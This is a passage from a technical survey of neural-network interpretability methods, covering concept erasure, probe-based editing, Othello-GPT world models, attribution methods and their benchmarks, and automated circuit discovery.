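μ is the average activation, δ is the difference between the two class averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how the activation's entries vary together. The fraction is on average exactly 1 higher for one class than for the other, so subtracting the fraction times δ makes the two class averages equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-valued variable. Deleting the component along δ does not always give the same result as LEACE, but *MidSteer* (2026) proves that it does when the activations average zero and their entries are uncorrelated with a variance of 1.

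The choice of deletion method can change the conclusion. *LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags. The older method deleted 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly readable, while LEACE deleted 17 and left nothing a linear classifier could use to predict them. The older method did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE did little damage until layer 8 and the most at layer 11, so the two methods point to different layers as the place where BERT relies on parts of speech.

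The researchers also erased part of speech at every layer of larger language models, refitting LEACE after each layer because each edit changes the input to later layers. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting random directions left the loss at 0.69, while SAL, an older erasure method, raised it to 3.24. All of these models depended on something that LEACE removed, but using only SAL would have led to a large overestimate of how much.

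LEACE has its own blind spot, because the rest of the network isn't linear. Take a transformer whose residual stream holds an embedding of a, a number from 0 to 112, and suppose the 113 embeddings are linearly independent. A researcher uses LEACE to erase a² mod 113. Each nonzero n has the same square as 113 − n, so LEACE has to give every such pair the same average, μ:

n → μ + d,  113 − n → μ − d

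Each pair has a different d, so all 113 numbers still occupy different points. A linear probe can no longer read the square, but a nonlinear layer could still recover it, so the test could miss a network that uses a². The points have also moved, which may cause mistakes in a network that uses a without ever squaring it. The test could then wrongly indicate that this network uses a².

Erasure can also be incomplete. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts erasing a variable across all the data with erasing it within each class of the main task. Two groups can have the same average overall but differ in opposite directions within two task classes, and a network that has already identified the class could use the difference. A later layer may also recompute an erased variable from other positions, so erasing it does little harm to performance even though the network uses it.

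### Editing along a probe's direction

A researcher can also try to change a variable's value, rather than erase it, by pushing the activations along the direction a probe has found. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this on the name-and-task problem. When Pythia-1.4B gave the wrong task, they pushed its activation away from that answer and towards another, by half the activation's length. Of 271 errors made by the fully trained model, pushing towards the correct answer fixed 241. Pushing towards whichever answer the probe read fixed 174, and an equally strong push in a random direction fixed 21.

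Adding the probe's direction to the activation changes the output, but as they point out, this doesn't show that the unedited network uses that direction. For example, suppose the activation is (z, 0) and the network outputs the second entry, so the output is always 0 regardless of z. A probe with weights (1, 1) reads z perfectly, and adding (1, 1) to the activation raises the output by 1. The output rises only because the edit changes the second entry, which never carried z, so the network doesn't use z even though both tests succeed.

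An edit is better evidence when the algorithm predicts a specific new output that would be hard to produce by accident.

### Othello-GPT

Board games provide such predictions. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from only the list of earlier moves, and its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Another version was trained without any games that began with one particular move of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%, so memorised games could not explain the result.

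The rules suggest an obvious intermediate variable, the state of the board. Probes with one hidden layer could tell whether a square was empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, against about 26% for an untrained network. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activation x by gradient descent until the probe read a different colour there:

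x′ = x − α × (gradient of the probe's loss for the desired board)

Here α sets the size of each step. Editing a single layer was not enough, because the next layer restored the original colour using information from before the edit, so they repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards. To measure errors, they took the network's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. Across 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Othello-GPT could not have seen those boards in training, so the second result is strong evidence that it works out moves from its representation of the board.

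Linear probes for black and white had done badly, and Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe could read the board almost perfectly when discs were labelled as the current player's or the opponent's. Adding that probe's direction to the activations worked about as well as gradient descent, with 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the direction for "empty" to remove a disc from the board left 0.02 errors.

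Yet Othello-GPT does not seem to rely on the board alone to find legal moves. If it always worked out the board first, the complete board should become readable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found that the moves became readable first. Editing the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network was still using it, but a successful edit does not show that a network uses nothing else. They suggest that several circuits operate together, some of which find legal moves by simpler rules when few squares are empty.

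Later work has mostly supported the basic finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the literature with an account in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. The late-game results fit that account less well.

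Sudoku provides a similar case with a weaker test. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found that linear probes could read perfectly which digits were still possible in each cell. The probe directions for cells in the same row, column or box partly overlapped, which suggests that their transformer did not keep a separate list for every cell. Probes for whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or box were also perfect, and the lists for the cells follow from these by a linear formula, so decodability alone could not show which set of variables the network had stored.

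Kniazev and Fijalkow then edited the row, column and box directions to indicate that the digit the network was about to place was already in that row, column and box. The rules require the top prediction to change, and it did in 99% of cases. This is a weaker test than the Othello edits, which had to produce a particular set of moves, because many kinds of damage would also change a prediction.

### Tracking permutations

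A network may compute a board state systematically or, as jylin04 and colleagues argued for Othello-GPT in 2024, with a bag of heuristics. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, chose a task for which they could write down several possible algorithms in advance. A language model reads a series of instructions for rearranging three or five objects and must give their order after each one. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, and trained it further on sequences of 100 rearrangements.

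The simplest algorithm applies the rearrangements one at a time. A faster one combines neighbouring rearrangements in groups that double in size at each layer:

a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

A third possibility is that the network computes parity first. Any rearrangement can be made by a series of swaps, and for a given rearrangement the number of swaps is either always even or always odd. Adding up the parities of the instructions gives the parity of the final order, which rules out half the possible answers. The network can do this in a few layers and work out the rest by grouping.

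Li and colleagues derived the results to expect under each algorithm before running the probes and interventions. If the network groups rearrangements, the share of final orders that a probe can read should roughly double with each layer. If it also uses the parity shortcut, a probe should be able to read the parity at a much earlier layer than the full order.

For the intervention, they changed the first instruction, which changed the final answer. Then they restored the original activations at one layer, from the first position up to a chosen one, to see whether the original answer came back. With eight instructions and the grouping algorithm, restoring the first position is enough before any layer has run. After one layer, the restored stretch has to reach the second position, because the network will now read a₀ as part of a₀a₁. After two layers it has to reach the fourth position, and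 after three, the eighth. A network that applied the instructions one by one would show a different pattern.

Some trained models matched the predictions for grouping, and others matched the predictions for grouping with the parity shortcut, even when they differed only in the order of their training data. None matched the predictions for the step-by-step algorithm. Whenever the probe results supported one algorithm, the intervention results supported the same one. In the models with the shortcut, restoring too short a stretch in the middle layers specifically produced answers with the wrong parity, as predicted.

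Other evidence was consistent with this. The shortcut models had attention heads that focused on instructions with odd parity, and as sequences got longer, these models began to get the order wrong while still getting the parity right. Li and colleagues call their tests necessary but not sufficient, because a real model may use features that none of the idealised algorithms include. Even so, the results would be hard to explain if the probes had found only information the models didn't use.

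### Steering without decoding

Interventions can also succeed where decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, Nadaf averaged a model's activations on 15 prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average for 15 prompts without examples, and added the difference, called a function vector, to the activations on new prompts.

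Nadaf tested whether the answer was already readable in the intermediate layers by applying the model's own unembedding to them, a technique called the logit lens. The logit lens counted as successful if the right token was among the ten highest-scoring at least 10% of the time, and steering counted as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10%. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, both methods succeeded in 58 and neither did in one. Nadaf had expected many cases where the answer was readable but steering failed, but found three. In the other ten, steering worked but the logit lens failed at every layer. With the base version of Llama 3.1, for example, steering produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the logit lens never exceeded 5.6%.

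Some of these answers were present in a form that the unembedding cannot decode. A probe with a hidden layer found them in five of the ten cases, after Nadaf subtracted its score on a control task with shuffled labels. The control was essential for a task that asked for the colours of objects. The probe had the right answer among its top ten 82% to 88% of the time, but it did at least as well with shuffled labels, because ten guesses cover most common colours.

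In the remaining five cases, no decoder that Nadaf tried could find the answer. The probes had only about 70 different training inputs per task, so a larger dataset might reveal more. A simpler explanation for why steering can work without a readable answer is that the model may not have started on the task when the decoders examined it, which was before steering and without any worked examples. Nadaf argues that a function vector acts as an instruction, which the later layers then carry out. In the capitals example, the vector worked best at layer 4 of 32. When Nadaf projected function vectors onto the vocabulary, they mostly matched unrelated tokens instead of answers. Successful steering at a layer therefore does not show that the model had already computed the answer there.

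## Scoring attribution methods against the inputs that matter

Attribution methods define an input's contribution differently, so they can give the same input quite different scores without any of them being wrong. It can therefore be hard to say which inputs should score highly, even when we know the network's algorithm.

### Five methods and the choices they require

Gradient saliency scores each input by how fast the output F changes with it:

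gradient score for i = ∂F/∂xᵢ at the input x

The gradient needs no baseline, but it describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only input.

Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image or embeddings of zero. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

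IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so x gets a score of 2 × 1/2 = 1. The scores for all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Using 20 to 300 points along the line usually approximates the integral well enough, and users can check this by comparing the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′).

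Occlusion replaces part of the input and measures how much the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square over an image and recorded the classifier's output. The user has to choose how large a patch to replace and what to replace it with.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also covers combinations of inputs. It reveals the inputs one at a time and averages the change that input i makes over every possible order:

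SHAPᵢ = sum over sets S without i of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

M is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the expected output given only the inputs in S. Most implementations estimate f(S) by filling in the other inputs from a background dataset, which the user must supply. The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so large networks need approximations. One of these, DeepSHAP, passes contributions backwards through the network layer by layer.

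LIME, the method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. For images, it needs a segmentation algorithm to divide the picture into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels. LIME switches random sets of superpixels off, for instance by replacing each with the average of its neighbours, and runs the network on the results. In the notation of *GLIME* (2023), slightly simplified, the scores are the weights v that minimise:

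average over z of π(z) × (f(z) − v · z)² + λ|v|²

Here z records which superpixels are on (1) or off (0), π gives more weight to versions close to the original, and λ penalises large scores. Every pixel in a superpixel gets the same score, so the map will be poor if the segmentation is.

Two attribution methods can disagree even with the same baseline. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. SHAP splits the credit equally because the output stays at 0 until both inputs change from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

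### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Gradients need a function that is also defined between 0 and 1, and a simple choice is:

F(a, b) = a + b − 2ab

Its gradient is 1 − 2b for a and 1 − 2a for b. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs equal α along the line, so:

IG for a = 1 × ∫₀¹ (1 − 2α) dα = 0

The score for b is also 0, yet changing either input alone would change the output from 0 to 1. Raising a increases the output on the first half of the line and decreases it on the second, so the two effects cancel. Any complete method that treats the inputs symmetrically gives the same result, because F is 0 at both ends of the line and the two equal scores must add up to 0.

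At (1, 0) the output is 1, and input a scores 1. Input b scores 0 because it is at its baseline value, so the factor b − b′ is zero. But flipping b would change the output from 1 to 0.

| Method | Scores for a and b at (1, 1) | Scores for a and b at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Occlusion, replacing with 0 | −1, −1 | 1, 0 |
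| Integrated gradients or SHAP, averaged over all four inputs as baselines | −1/4, −1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

An input can score zero in this table even if the function depends on it. With a different baseline, the same methods give both inputs equal, nonzero scores. The gradient does best here, but even it doesn't distinguish exclusive-or from a − b at (1, 0), where both functions have the same output and gradients.

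### Same function, same scores

Integrated gradients depends only on the function a network computes. If two networks have equal outputs for all inputs, they get the same scores, however differently they work inside. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance and argue that every attribution method should have it. They illustrate it with two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

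g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g always have equal outputs, although f subtracts 1 after applying ReLU to x₁ and g subtracts it before. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline backwards through the layers, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g.

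Someone who wants to know which inputs mattered has good reason to prefer the method that gives one answer. But a score that is the same for every algorithm computing the function can't show which algorithm a network runs. SHAP has the same limitation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that scores without this invariance may carry information about the implementation, such as the architecture. Even so, DeepLIFT's scores of 2 and −1 don't show where g does its subtraction. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work addresses neither the interactions between inputs nor the logic a network uses.

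The guarantee applies only to networks that agree on every possible input. Trained networks may agree on the data and differ between data points. For example, this function matches F on all four exclusive-or inputs:

G(a, b) = a + b − 2a²b

At (1, 1), integrated gradients gives a and b scores of 0 each for F, but −1/3 and 1/3 for G. SHAP with a baseline of (0, 0) uses only the four real inputs, so it gives F and G identical scores.

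Networks that read tokens are in a similar position, because the line from a baseline to an embedding passes through points that match no token. Gradient-based scores can therefore differ between networks that always give the same answers. Gradient symmetricity differed in this way between the Clock and the Pizza, as their formulas predicted. Without such a prediction, a difference in scores might only reflect how training shaped the function at points the network never receives as input.

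### AttributionLab

To benchmark attribution methods, researchers often design a dataset in which only certain features predict the label, train a network on it and assume that the network uses all of those features. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *AttributionLab*. They trained a network on just two images, each with one object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge. Both objects identified the class, and the network reached 100% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed at 100% when it was shown only the edge objects, but fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when it was shown only the central ones. A benchmark that assumed the network used the central objects would have penalised a method for correctly giving them no credit.

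Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand as well. Their main network finds the most common colour in an image, not counting the background. Its basic part detects whether a whole number x is greater than i:

I>ᵢ(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

This is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting two such detectors gives one that responds only to the number N:

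I_N(x) = ReLU(I>ₙ₋₁(x) − I>ₙ(x)), with n = N

To recognise a colour, the network needs a match on all three of its red, green and blue values:

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

Each image has four patches in different colours on a dark grey background of (20, 20, 20). For orange, (255, 127, 0), a pixel that matches all three values gets 3 − 2 = 1, while a pixel that matches two gets 0. Convolutional layers then count the pixels of each colour, and a softmax turns the counts into probabilities. Pixels of the winning colour should get a score of 1, background pixels 0, and pixels of the other three colours −1, because they make the winner less likely.

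Trained networks often behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues added channels that respond to any colour other than the four patch colours and the background, and connected them at random to the counting layers. Black, a common default baseline, activates these channels.

They graded each map against the key with versions of precision and recall that allow for continuous scores. If aⱼ is a pixel's score, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and gⱼ is its value in the key, then:

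precision = sum of |aⱼgⱼ| / sum of |aⱼ|

recall = sum of |aⱼgⱼ| / sum of |gⱼ|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A method needed an F1 of at least 0.5 to pass. This is a low threshold, because a map that gave every pixel the same score would reach it if a third of the pixels were relevant.

| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Black baseline | Failed |
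| Integrated gradients, occlusion | True background as baseline | Passed |
| LIME | Felzenszwalb segmentation | Failed |
| LIME | Quickshift segmentation | Passed, but failed at 0.6 |
| LIME | SAM segmentation | Passed, also at 0.6 |
| DeepSHAP | Signs ignored | Passed |
| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative pixels alone | Failed |
| GradCAM, IBA, ExPerturb | Positive pixels only, smoothed key | Passed |

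The last three methods produce blurry maps and cannot give negative scores, so Zhang and colleagues tested them against an easier answer key. DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, which would mislead a user about which colours counted against the winner.

The results for integrated gradients and occlusion depended on whether the baseline was black or very dark grey, a difference that is hard to see. The testers knew the right baseline because they had built the network, but users of an ordinary network don't. The benchmark therefore shows that these methods can work, but it doesn't show that they will work with default settings.

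A second network counts the white pixels in an image and outputs the remainder after division by 30. Integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another method that works backwards through the layers, all scored almost perfectly on nearly every image. But these maps don't show that the network takes a remainder. A network that only counted white pixels would have the same integrated gradients map once both maps were scaled to a maximum of 1. The exclusive-or problem also recurs in an image with 60 white pixels. The output is 0, the same as for a black image, so the scores have to add up to zero. Since the white pixels are interchangeable, each gets zero, even though removing any one would change the output to 29.

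### Scores based on perturbing the image

When researchers don't know which pixels matter, they often check an attribution map by changing the image and measuring how the output changes. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds pixels in the order of their scores. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of N pixels and compares the change in output with the sum of their scores. All three create images that may be unlike those the network was trained on, so the output can change for reasons unrelated to the pixels' importance.

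Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by each of these measures and by F1 for the positive pixels in the key. They then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones:

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable on unseen colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Ignores unseen colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

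On the unpredictable network, Insertion ranked integrated gradients first, while the key ranked it seventh. With only eight methods, a correlation must reach about 0.74 to be unlikely by chance, so even on the more predictable network only Sensitivity-N clearly agreed with the key. Adapted versions of the three measures agreed with the key much more closely on the white-pixel network, with correlations of 0.94 to 1.00. The replacement colour there was black, the same as the true background.

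Perturbation measures can also give good scores to maps that contain no information. Average Drop multiplies the image by the map and measures how much the network's confidence falls. A map with 1 at every pixel leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tests a map with 0.5 at every pixel except two. On ImageNet photographs, its Average Drop was comparable to that of real attribution methods.

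Their own benchmark relies on designed data, with six kinds of shapes placed on crowded backgrounds and the same mix of backgrounds for every class. Networks reach about 99% accuracy on it. This is a good reason to penalise a map that highlights the background. But it does not show that a network uses a whole square rather than just its corners, so a map that highlights only the corners might be correct and still be penalised.

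### Watermarks and brightness

Many users want attribution methods to reveal when a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as recognising horses by a photographer's watermark. In a 2019 study, LRP highlighted such a watermark. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attribution methods highlight watermarks because the network relies on them or because they stand out.

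They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 9,600 photographs in three versions. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped predict the label. In the balanced version, half of each had one, and in the third version none did. The networks trained on the confounded version learned to rely on the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve was 0.92 on confounded test images but fell to 0.79 on balanced ones, whereas the networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on both.

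Clark and colleagues then ran every network on the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image, ignoring signs. For all five methods and all three kinds of training, this ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained:

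| Method | Watermark present or absent | Confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% |

An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, gave similar results, with the watermark explaining 39% of the variation. Training mattered more in one comparison, between networks trained without watermarks and the balanced networks, where the difference explained 10% to 33% of the variation. The watermark received the most importance in the networks trained without it.

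Another test reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones, without changing how the pictures looked. The watermark brightens the image, so it lowered pixel values under the new encoding. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε then gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. This may be because it multiplies the averaged gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a baseline of zero, a pixel whose value is near zero gets a score near zero however much the network depends on it. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, which is consistent with these methods being sensitive to edges.

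A second experiment changed the brightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. Of the five methods, all but deconvolution gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter images, whether or not brightness had been a clue in training.

These results are strong evidence against using such maps with default settings to find shortcuts, but weaker evidence that the maps are wrong about the networks. A feature can influence a network without being informative about the class. As Clark and colleagues point out, a network trained on balanced data may use the watermark to subtract its effect from the pixels underneath. The watermark also affected networks trained without it, whose area under the curve fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on confounded ones. Assigning the watermark some importance was therefore justified in all three cases, but the methods failed to show that the confounded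 networks relied on it much more. The experiment also covered only one type of architecture.

### An impossibility result

Better settings can't remove every problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a user with scores from any complete and linear method, such as integrated gradients or SHAP, can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at how the model behaves near an input. For example, the user might want to know whether raising an applicant's income would raise the predicted chance of getting a loan. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

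For a model F with one input, x = 1, and a baseline of 0, completeness fixes the score at F(1) − F(0), whatever the slope at 1. Two models can have the same values at 0 and 1 even though one is rising at 1 and the other is falling. Their scores are equal, so a user can't tell from them which way the output will move. The general proof builds such pairs for any two behaviours the user might want to distinguish.

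The theorem requires that the inputs can vary around the point of interest and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. If the user knows that the model is linear, most methods describe it correctly. The theorem also does not apply to the plain gradient, which gives the right answer for a small enough neighbourhood.

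The result is about the worst case. Formally, it says that:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here specificity is the lowest chance of a correct conclusion among models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest chance among models with the second. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both. Networks found by training might be easier to explain than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution scores could predict which way an input moves the output and whether the output is sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near random on images.

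The exclusive-or function on two-valued inputs doesn't meet these conditions, but zero attribution scores on it are misleading in the same way. Unlike the user in the theorem, a tester with an answer key already knows how the network behaves. But a method's good results on one network don't justify interpreting its scores the same way on another.

### Changing the definition or the question

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, respond that the usual axioms are too restrictive. Three of these axioms are completeness for a fixed baseline, linearity, and a score of zero for inputs that never affect the output. They prove that any method satisfying these three and a continuity condition equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus an error that shrinks as the model gets closer to linear. They suggest that such methods may therefore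 share known faults of gradient-times-input, including its tendency to act as an edge detector, which would fit the watermark results.

Their alternative keeps only linearity. It starts with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, assigns scores to those, and builds up the scores of other models by adding boxes together. With one natural choice for the boxes, the score of the first of two inputs is the model's average output when that input is held fixed:

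score for x₁ = ∫₀¹ F(x₁, y) dy

For the exclusive-or function, this gives a + 1/2 − a = 1/2. Both inputs now get credit at (1, 1), though the score is 1/2 for every positive value of a. The new definition avoids the misleading zero but doesn't show how the inputs combine. Other choices of boxes give other methods, including some existing ones, so the user still has to decide which definition fits the question.

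When inputs are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. One workaround is to rank inputs for an ensemble of models. This can help show which inputs matter for the task, but it doesn't show which of two correlated inputs a particular network relies on, and that may be what the tester wants to find.

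Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a narrower question and answering it by running the model. To find out whether an input matters, the user can vary it and see whether the output changes by more than some amount ε. Suppose the input varies over a range set by δ, and the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input. Then n random trials never raise a false alarm, and in the worst case they detect a real effect with probability:

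sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, and a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs for ten inputs. Random trials are unnecessary when a network has a small set of possible inputs. A tester can run all four exclusive-or inputs, or all 12,769 pairs in arithmetic mod 113, and see exactly when changing one input changes the answer.

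## Finding a circuit and comparing it with the true one

Running all 12,769 pairs through the arithmetic network shows which inputs matter for each answer, but not which parts of the network do the arithmetic. Circuit discovery is the search for those parts. Several algorithms now automate this search, and when a network's true circuit is known, a tester can count how many of the parts they return are correct.

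### From a task to a circuit

The search begins with a task, which Hanna and colleagues define as a set of paired inputs and a measure of performance. To study subject–verb agreement, a researcher can pair a clean input, "The keys on the cabinet", with a corrupted one, "The key on the cabinet", and measure the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". As with the prompts about France and Italy, the search can find only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs, so a component that detects that a verb should come next will look irrelevant.

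The researcher then chooses the units of the circuit. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that can read its output. GPT-2 small has 156 such nodes and 32,491 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. A list of edges is more precise than a list of nodes because it can include the connections from A to B and from B to C while leaving out a direct connection from A to C that does nothing.

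The next choice is what to put in place of everything outside the circuit. Hanna and colleagues use values from the corrupted input. Each node v then receives:

input to v = sum over edges from u to v of [ i × z + (1 − i) × z′ ]

Here i is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not, z is the output of u in the current run, and z′ is its output on the corrupted input. Setting every i to 1 gives an ordinary run on the clean input, and setting every i to 0 gives the same result as a run on the corrupted input.

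Next, an algorithm scores the edges and prunes those that seem unimportant. Some of the remaining edges may still be useless. A node that has lost all its incoming edges receives only corrupted values, so Hanna and colleagues delete it, along with any node that has lost all its outgoing edges. Finally, the researcher measures the circuit's faithfulness or, if the true circuit is known, compares the found circuit with it edge by edge.

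### ACDC and subnetwork probing

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the method of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output:

```
circuit = all edges
for each node v, from the output back to the input:
    for each edge e into v:
        change = D(circuit without e) - D(circuit)
        if change < threshold:
            remove e from the circuit
```

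D measures how far the circuit's outputs are from the full network's, usually by KL divergence. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. ACDC never restores an edge it has removed, so it tests each edge in a circuit without the edges removed earlier, and the result can depend on the order of testing. This is why ACDC removed the first of two interchangeable heads in Conmy and colleagues' toy transformer but kept the second. The method is also slow because each test needs a new run of the network.

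Subnetwork probing, despite its name, does not train a classifier on activations. It gives every node an adjustable mask, which determines whether the node keeps its own output, and fits all the masks together by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed:

loss = D(masked network) + λ × amount of the network kept

Raising λ makes the circuit smaller. An edge-level version gives each edge its own mask.

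### Attribution inside the network

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids testing edges one at a time by estimating the effect of corrupting each edge from a gradient. If L is the loss, for instance the performance measure with its sign reversed, the score is:

EAP score for the edge from u to v = (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂(input to v)

This first-order approximation multiplies the change in what the edge carries by the gradient of the loss at v. Hanna and colleagues point out that the formula is essentially the same as an older attribution method, which multiplies the gradient for an input token by the token's difference from a baseline. Here, the corrupted input is the baseline.

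EAP therefore has the same weakness as gradient-based scores for inputs: it can give a score of 0 to an edge that affects the output. Suppose u passes on a number x unchanged, and the later nodes compute Sundararajan and colleagues' function F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat above x = 1. If x is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting the edge changes F from 1 to 0. But the gradient of F at x = 2 is 0, so the EAP score, with F in place of the loss, is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0.

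Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP-IG, borrows from integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over m points on a straight line between the token embeddings of the corrupted input, x′, and those of the clean input, x:

EAP-IG score = (z′ − z) · (1/m) × sum over k = 1 to m of ∂L/∂(input to v) at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)

They found m = 5 was enough. In the example, the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average gradient is 0.4, so the score is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, close to the true change of −1. Averaging also allows KL divergence to be used as the loss. EAP cannot use it because it takes its gradient on the uncorrupted network, where the divergence from the network's own output and the gradient of that divergence are both zero.

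Circuit discovery and attribution are thus less distinct than their histories suggest, since the same formula can score a word in the input or a connection between two layers. Circuit discovery goes further by assembling the scores into a subgraph and testing it as a whole. That last step matters because edges can depend on one another. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, define the interaction between two edges as:

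interaction = effect of corrupting both − effect of corrupting the first − effect of corrupting the second

When either of two backup edges is enough to keep the output at 1, their interaction is −1 − 0 − 0 = −1. Adding the edges' separate scores would miss this interaction.

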